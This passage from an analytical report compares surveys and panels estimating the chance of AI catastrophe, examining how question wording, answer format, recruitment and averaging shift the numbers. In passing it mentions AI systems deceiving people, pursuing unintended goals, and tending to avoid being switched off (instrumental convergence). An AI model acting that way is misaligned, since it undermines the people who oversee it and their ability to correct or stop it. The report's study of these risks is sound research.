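### The same experts on a much smaller event

Wave 9 also included a question on whether an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

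In the same survey and with the same deadline, the same experts gave 62% for one kind of AI disaster and 2% for another. Those estimates are 4.4 apart in log odds, while Amodei's untranslated 25% and the panel's 5% for 2100 are only 1.8 apart. A headline such as "experts expect an AI disaster" could accurately refer to the 62%, but a forecaster would learn very little from it about the target question.

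### Language models on the target question

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts of the same catastrophe from four leading language models. At launch, their median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the experts' figure. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

The institute takes these forecasts seriously partly because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But the four models are no more independent of one another than the 200 that answered Grace's question, and their answers for 2100 are as hard to check as anyone else's. The 12.3% is a weak reason to think that 5% may be too low.

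The institute's announcement also describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, though he mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came from 37 countries. To take part, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing the whole group's answers and reasons. Many became co-authors of the paper.

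For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. The experts did this once for business as usual, with no new precautions, and once assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for some of the highest-rated risks.

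| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, political persuasion and weapons design that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accidents. Misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is closest to what Hinton worries about.

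Eighteen of the 24 risks had estimates of 10% or more, but the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from the individual estimates alone. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they all tended to strike together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. According to the paper, the risks are probably correlated. They also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

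The study gets a medium grade. It had three rounds and written reasons, but the researchers chose the experts for their knowledge rather than their forecasting record. The event being forecast is also much less clearly defined than LEAP's.

### Why the Delphi figure is higher than LEAP's

The two panels seem to contradict each other about the next few years. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031:

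> 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or roughly 15% by 2031

This multiplies two medians, so it is only approximate. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 17.5%.

The Delphi panel gave a probability of 21.5% by September 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone. Its threshold for deaths was a million, compared with LEAP's 50, and both used $100 billion for financial damage. Almost any single disaster that met the Delphi definition through deaths or financial damage would also have met LEAP's, so the Delphi figure ought to be lower than LEAP's.

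Intangible harm is the most obvious explanation. An AI system that helped a government end free elections could be catastrophic in the Delphi study without killing anyone or costing $100 billion, but LEAP members would not have counted it. If the Delphi experts agreed with LEAP's 15.5% for deaths and financial damage, at least 6 points of their 21.5%, more than a quarter, would have to come from intangible harm. The share could be larger because LEAP's figure covers every kind of AI accident, including one that kills 60 people, which would only reach the middle or fourth level of the Delphi scale. If a third of LEAP's events were catastrophic on that scale, they would account for about 5 points, leaving 16 for intangible harm.

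The figures for other risks support the same conclusion. The experts gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from AI that spreads false information by mistake. It is easier to imagine this undermining a democracy than killing a million people. According to the paper, permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths, so the thresholds for different kinds of harm aren't equivalent.

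The Delphi experts also judged the harm a risk might do over five years, whereas LEAP members judged a single event. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five more years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. If AI caused most of those losses, a Delphi expert could reasonably call the total catastrophic, even if no single attack came near LEAP's threshold. The financial scale also left a gap between $10 billion, the top of "severe", and $100 billion, the bottom of "catastrophic", so someone who expected a loss of $50 billion had to pick one or the other.

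The choice of average also affects the comparison, because the Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians. If five experts answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 65%, their mean would be 21.4%, almost exactly the Delphi result, but their median would be 10%, below LEAP's 15.5%. The actual Delphi answers may be less lopsided than that, though the paper reports that experts diverged sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were.

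Finally, the business-as-usual estimate assumes no new precautions, while LEAP members could allow for them. With precautions, the estimate falls from 21.5% to 12%, which alone puts it below LEAP's figure. The Delphi experts may still have been more worried than LEAP's, since they specialise in AI risk, but the numbers don't prove it.

Neither figure is much help in answering the target question. LEAP's experts gave roughly 15% for a major harm event by 2031 but only 0.3% for a catastrophe on the target's scale by 2030, a difference of about 50 times. Converting the Delphi result into an estimate for the target question would require guessing a similar factor, and the estimate would depend more on that guess than on the Delphi result.

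### People who already work on the problem

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk sent attendees a questionnaire. Of those who replied, 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and all the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

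The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would count. It also differs from the target question in what it requires. Humans losing control of their future without dying would qualify, but a disaster that killed a fifth of them and left the rest to recover would not. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future without humans as they exist today if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another took the word to mean that humanity had lost control and that few or none of its values survived.

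These respondents also expect powerful AI sooner than LEAP's experts do. Their median date for AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs, including physical work, was 2033. Among the 59, those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates would account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

The grade is low because people answered once, without discussing their estimates first. Amodei's 25% would be an ordinary answer in this community, whatever he meant by it. But the community's 25% is not an expert consensus, because people who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it.

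*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on people who attended a talk at Harvard University and answered an adapted version of the question in Grace's survey. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament is older, but it is more structured than any other study of its size. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects made and explained forecasts, read one another's reasons, debated them and revised their forecasts.

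The organisers in 2022 could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they offered participants money for persuading each other. They also tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the others' forecasts.

These were the medians for 2100:

| Event | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
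| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |

The question in the second row is nearly the same as the target question. On it, the experts' odds were about six times the superforecasters'. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war.

The experts behind the 12% in 2022 and LEAP's 5% in 2026 are different people, whom the institute recruited in different ways, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

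The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that part of a high p(doom) reflects a general view of how fragile the world is rather than knowledge of AI. If an AI leader has also estimated the probability of nuclear war or a pandemic, that estimate is useful context, because a 20% estimate for AI is more informative when the person's estimates for other risks are low.

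The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right, because predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Few people changed their minds, even with money on offer. Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One said he often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another wanted live calls instead of written comments. The tournament still deserves a high grade, but its results are closer to what two groups already believed than to what they would conclude after a thorough debate.

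### When sceptics and worriers argued it out

In 2023 the institute ran a more focused debate as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

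During the discussion, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Moving a typical sceptic to the worried group's view would still take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

The procedure was very good, but the numbers are easy to misuse. The institute chose these people for their opinions, so neither median describes what experts in general believe, and the average of the two depends on how many people the organisers invited from each side. The result is more useful as a warning about the limits of deliberation. If two well-informed groups can discuss the question at length and remain this far apart, their disagreement is probably not about facts that one side had missed, and a longer or better-organised panel would probably not settle it.

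### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, produced the survey that journalists cite most often. Grace and her colleagues ran it in autumn 2023 among researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Participants saw different versions of the extinction question, and the medians were between 5% and 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

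The survey gets a low grade because, although its questions had fixed wording, participants answered alone and only once, and nobody scored their answers. The version of the question with a median answer of 5% also set no deadline, so one researcher could have had the next thirty years in mind and another the next thousand.

LEAP's experts and the AI Impacts respondents both gave 5%, but for different events. LEAP's event has to happen by 2100 and kill a tenth of humanity. The AI Impacts event can happen at any time and need not kill anyone, but it has to be permanent. The match is a coincidence, so the two numbers are not independent confirmations of 5%.

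The surveys are better at showing how the field's expectations have moved. The median date for human-level AI was 2061 in the results Grace and colleagues published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But the surveys had different sets of respondents, which may explain some of the change.

AI Impacts does not appear to have published results from a 2024 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2023 answers as its human comparison. Those answers are now three years old, and LEAP's members noticeably revised their expectations about AI within nine months.

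### Surveys that don't give a probability

Other surveys on the same subject have produced headlines but no number that a forecaster can use. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

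The same person could be in both majorities, even though the results seem to conflict. A researcher who put the risk of catastrophe at 3% might not call it a serious concern but still think it high enough to justify slowing down. Others might want a slower pace because of jobs or surveillance. Neither result should change an estimate of the target question much.

### The studies side by side

The last column of the table compares each event with the target question. Only the questions put to LEAP, the tournament and the language models match it. The results are medians, except in the Delphi study.

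| Study | Who answered | Event and deadline | Result | Structure | Fit with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, May to June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 5% (2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid) | Medium | Very close |
| LEAP, May to June 2026 | Expert panel | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% | Medium | Far smaller event |
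| Language models, September 2026 | Four AI models | Same catastrophe as LEAP, by 2100 | 12.3% | No human panel | Very close |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | Low | Any cause, and need not be deadly |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists | Catastrophic harm, including intangible harm, by 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, highest 21.5% (means) | Medium | Far smaller event, near deadline |
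| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline in the main version | 5% to 10% | Low | Need not be deadly or happen by 2100 |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 worried and 11 sceptical participants | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% | High | More extreme event |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | AI causes extinction, by 2100 | 3% and 0.38% | High | Sets a minimum |
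| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% and 2.1% | High | Very close |

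## How wording, format and recruitment move the answers

A panel can follow a careful procedure and still produce a number that depends on how the organisers asked the question and whom they invited. Before relying on a survey result, a forecaster can check six things:

1. Did people answer in percentages or in odds, and did they see any examples first?
2. Did other versions of the question get similar answers?
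3. Which earlier estimates had the participants seen?
4. Whom did the organisers invite, and who replied or dropped out?
5. Does the headline describe the question that people answered?
6. How far apart were the individual answers?

### Percentages or odds

The largest effect comes from a side study to the 2022 tournament. The organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

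The estimate for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000 and the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000. Some retellings compare the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI, which doubles the apparent drop. In log odds, the fall from 5% is more than seven times the gap between Amodei's unadjusted 25% and LEAP's 5%. If experts were nearly as sensitive to the format of the question, it would matter far more than the choice between a panel and a chief executive.

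The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which change lowered the estimates. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately. One group could see the lightning example written as 0.0003%, and another could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

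Answer format probably has some effect on the estimates people give. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a "5% chance" as a smaller risk than "1 in 20". Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may therefore be comfortable writing 5%, but give odds much lower than 1 in 20 if asked for odds instead.

Katja Grace replies to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys. To her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once. A person who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% meant a tiny chance, the many answers of 10% and 50% would also be hard to interpret. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers, although they had had more time to notice an overestimate. Even if the effect is real,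 nobody has shown that the lower numbers are better.

Her argument about whole numbers is convincing, but rounding isn't the only possible problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, people may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible". The figure turns up suspiciously often. The college graduates gave 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100, and another public sample of 395 people, described in *public opinion about existential risk*, gave 5% for extinction within 100 years. AI researchers gave 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI alone.

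The 395 people didn't write 5% for every period, though. Their medians were 1% for the next 50 years and 20% for the next 500. A steady risk of 5% per century would give about 2.5% and 23%, so their answers were fairly consistent, but they could still all be too high.

The spread of researchers' answers shows how much the format effect could distort the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 41% of respondents gave 10% or more in every version of the extinction question. If everyone who answered below 10% really meant a negligible chance, the median in the main version would fall from 5% to almost zero, but the mean would fall only from 16.2% to about 13%. A forecaster worried about format should therefore look at both the median and the mean.

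Structured panels are probably less vulnerable to these effects than the public. LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and the tournament's median superforecaster gave 0.0001% for extinction caused by AI by the same date. Since these respondents are clearly willing to use numbers far below 1%, a 100,000-fold error is unlikely, but a threefold or tenfold error would still matter and could go unnoticed.

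"We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said on the podcast published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*. He said the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding better methods among the institute's research aims. Until someone repeats the experiment with experts, the best survey questions show each answer in both formats, so that a person who types 5% also sees "1 in 20" and can reconsider.

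### Similar questions, different answers

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of its extinction question. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
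| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people favour round numbers, so a few answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the means also differ by 3.2 percentage points, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern.

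A likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. Interviewers also name mechanisms in their questions. Senator Cruz asked Musk about "killer robots annihilating humanity", which gave him a vivid story along with the event, and nobody knows how he would have answered a plainer question.

The 100-year deadline made little difference, perhaps because most researchers expect any such disaster within a century or because they paid little attention to the deadline. The time frame mattered a great deal to the sceptics in the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration. Karger said on the podcast that they put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, but gave a 30% chance to a broader set of bad AI outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The worried group gave that broader set 40%. It included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing,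 so the longer time frame doesn't explain the whole change in the sceptics' answers. Still, someone known as a sceptic may doubt only that a catastrophe will happen this century.

AI Impacts also asked every respondent how good or bad human-level AI would be in the long run, by dividing 100% among several outcomes, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The low mean is odd because the category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that human-level AI would exist. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the highest estimates, and people asked only for their p(doom) don't have to do that.

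The median answer was 5% in three of the four questions and 10% in the other. This suggests that wording didn't change the answers much, but all four questions asked for percentages, so the similar medians can't rule out an effect of format.

Questions about timing are much less stable. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how likely human-level AI was by certain years, and the other half by which year its probability would reach certain levels. Logically, both sets of answers should give the same curve, but the first group's implied a 50% chance after 34 years and the second group's after 17. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported that respondents to the 2016 survey didn't treat the two forms as equivalent. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it weights them equally, which produces the well-known date of 2047.

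The gap was even larger when the researchers changed the event slightly. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation seems to be little more than a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

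This matters for the target question because LEAP's estimate is five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. A forecaster choosing between those scenarios could find support for either in the AI Impacts dates.

### Numbers the participants had already seen

The tournament gave participants background reading on AI risk that included seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven were 5%. The experts' final median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, and they may have anchored on these earlier figures.

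One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% estimate as the most extreme respectable answer. Another recalled that perhaps one in eight members of his group had copied the structure of a published forecast by the researcher Joe Carlsmith and put in their own numbers. These are only recollections, and the superforecasters had the same reading material but gave 0.38%. To measure the list's effect, the organisers would have needed a group that didn't see it.

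If five informed people have put the risk near 5%, that is evidence, and a sensible forecaster would use it. But anyone who later treats the panel's answer and those earlier estimates as separate sources is partly counting the same evidence twice. Asking panelists for a first estimate before giving them the reading, as Delphi and the IDEA protocol can do, would produce both an independent estimate and an informed one.

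### Who replied

AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses in 2023 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace says this is typical for a survey of its size, and University College London's larger survey had a response rate of 4%. But non-response bias could still distort the results if the people who replied hold different opinions from those who didn't.

A small difference in response rates could raise a survey's median estimate. When AI Impacts asked about extremely bad outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. If exactly half of all the researchers contacted held that view, the survey would get 57.8% if about 17% of those researchers replied, compared with 13% of the rest. Any larger gap would mean that the median among everyone contacted was below 5%.

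To keep the gap small, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find from six leading publication venues, paid respondents $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first appeared on the third page of questions, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit because the subject annoyed them.

Grace also checked whether worried people dominated the sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave at least 5%, about 53% of the remaining respondents did too. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

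Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall risk estimate.

These checks make it very unlikely that campaigners produced the 5% median. They are less able to rule out a modest difference in response rates, such as 18% in one group and 12% in another. A true median of 3% would be consistent with all the checks, but 0.1% would be hard to reconcile with them.

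The best of the checks also suggests that the median owes little to expertise, because researchers who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else. Grace values the survey mainly because it disproves the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and she doesn't claim that its forecasts are reliable.

The tournament had a different recruitment problem. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and in which many people worry about AI. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter pointed out that few busy academics would choose to spend months debating the end of the world, so the experts who did may be unusual in other ways.

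The experts seem to have been more pessimistic than the superforecasters in general, not just about AI. They put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and extinction from nuclear war by then at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. If effective altruists' views had caused the gap, it should have been much wider for AI, because Toby Ord, a philosopher whose estimates are well known among them, put the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at only 0.1%. The experts were perhaps more pessimistic because pessimists are more likely to study catastrophes or to join a tournament about them.

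### Familiarity with the arguments

People chosen for their knowledge of AI may not know the arguments about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 machine-learning researchers, engineers and graduate students. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is central to most arguments that AI could be dangerous.

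People who knew the term were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they are unfamiliar with the research. If so, ordinary AI researchers would give lower risk estimates in a survey than they would after studying the subject.

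The evidence that learning about AI safety concepts makes people more worried is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Much of the correlation could come from about ten respondents who were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field had contacted directly. They know the vocabulary, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics.

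In an experiment, Field also had respondents read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and then rate the same statements again. Their views hardly changed. One short passage is a weak treatment, but if unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, a clear introduction to the argument should have had some visible effect.

About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been the most likely to reply. Forecasters can conclude from this survey that "AI expert" is a loose label and that many people described this way haven't studied the risk, but the survey gives them no good reason to adjust the experts' estimates up or down.

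### From the answers to the headline

Organisers can also introduce errors when they report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented LEAP's 23% for rapid AI progress as a probability, when it was a predicted share of panellists.

The share of panellists expected to pick "rapid" is the same as a probability only if the panel is certain to be unanimous. Suppose one expert is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of panellists will pick "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of an unmistakable breakthrough. If it happens, this expert expects everyone to pick "rapid", and if it doesn't, nobody. Both experts could answer 23%, although the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance. The second could just as reasonably answer 0%, the share they consider most likely.

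The institute asked the question this way because "rapid progress" has no official definition that a referee could apply in 2030. It can instead score each forecast against the panel's own vote. The design was defensible, but the institute described it incorrectly and corrected the description within weeks of readers' objections.

Two panellists who choose the same scenario may also have quite different futures in mind, a problem that a correction can't fix. In the exchange, one critic thought the "slow" scenario already described something close to human-level AI. A LEAP researcher replied that some people thought the world had already reached it.

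Summaries can also introduce errors. Journalists often shorten "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". AI Impacts acknowledges that this could mislead, because some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind and the share of the 5% that refers to literal extinction may be low. Even people who ran a study can misstate its results from memory. On the podcast, Karger said he thought the tournament's estimates for extinction caused by AI were 6% and 1%. The published results give those figures for extinction from any cause, so the error is easy to catch.

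### How far apart the answers are

A median can make a group look far more united than it is. In the tournament's individual answers on extinction caused by AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster's estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The estimates of all but two of the 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The experts' estimates for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

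The tournament also reported a range of uncertainty around each group's median, and for total extinction risk the top of that range was only two to five times the bottom. The range shows how much the median might change with another sample of similar people, so it can be narrow even when the people in the sample disagree widely. Hundreds of people could give answers ranging from 0.001% to 50% and still produce a stable median if enough of them wrote 1%.

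When answers are this far apart, the method of averaging can greatly change the result. For five invented estimates of 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 2% and 20%, the median is 0.4% and the mean is 4.5%, nearly all of it from the highest answer. Changing the lowest answer to 0% would barely affect either figure, but it would reduce the geometric mean (the fifth root of the estimates' product) from about 0.1% to zero.

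Some of the spread is error. In the AI Impacts survey, 196 people, about 7% of respondents, gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved away, even though anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20. The researchers removed those answers. Participants in the tournament described similar mistakes by their teammates.

Grace and colleagues accept that when experts disagree this much, most of them must be far from the truth, although the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. A single speaker's estimate doesn't have the benefit of averaging. Amodei's 25% is well within the range of the tournament's AI experts, so the number alone is no sign that he knows something they don't.

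### The same faults in an interview

Structured elicitation removes some of these faults. Fixed wording specifies the event and the deadline, and randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question shows how much the wording matters. A published questionnaire lets outsiders catch errors in the headline. But a panel that follows every rule can still answer on a misleading scale, start from the same well-known estimates and attract people who were already worried.

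Interviews have all these problems, and usually nobody can measure them. The guest answers once, in percentages, after whatever the host said, and we can't see how the same guest would have answered a differently worded question. Amodei's 25% may look more reliable than a survey with a 15% response rate, but only because an interview has no response rate to publish.

Speakers who try to adjust for other people's views add a further error. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which gives the tournament's peer-reviewed results, reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts. Hinton lowered his estimate from above 50% to between 10% and 20% out of respect for his colleagues' opinions. If he overestimated their forecasts in the same way, he didn't lower his own enough. A survey measures those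 opinions instead of relying on a speaker's guess, though it may measure them badly.

Among AI researchers, changing the wording of the extinction question has moved the median or the mean by a factor of about two. If LEAP's 5% could be off by the same factor in either direction, the range is roughly 2.5% to 10%. Recruitment can matter more, since the tournament's experts gave odds about six times as high as the superforecasters did on nearly the same event as the target question. The effect of format on experts is unknown, which is the main reason not to rule out that the right number is far below 2.5%.

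The interview may even have an advantage on format. People are as used to "1 in 4" as to 25%, so Amodei would probably give much the same answer in odds. A panellist who types 5% for an event she considers barely possible might give a different answer if asked for odds. An interviewer can also check by asking a guest who says "5%" whether "1 in 20" still sounds right.

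## Comparing track records on AI questions that have resolved

Because better wording can't show who is right about AI catastrophe, it helps to look at what many of the same people have predicted about test scores, inventions and dates. Some of those predictions have now come true or failed, and they show who has understood the pace of AI, which is one of the things a risk estimate depends on.

### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

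The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck.

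The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
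| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results have the same cause, language models improving faster than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A typical result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of only about 3, compared with about 65 for all four together if they were independent.

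The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology, not only to knowledge of language models.

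The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which makes it roughly as accurate as a participant who beats five sixths of the others. This is the tournament's best evidence for preferring a panel to a single speaker.

Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule and no signs of beating the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would also be right about AI catastrophe until the first one happened, so its success on these questions is not reassuring about the risk of catastrophe.

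An earlier contest showed the same pattern on AI. From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, collected forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the actual scores on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated the pace of progress. The best calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

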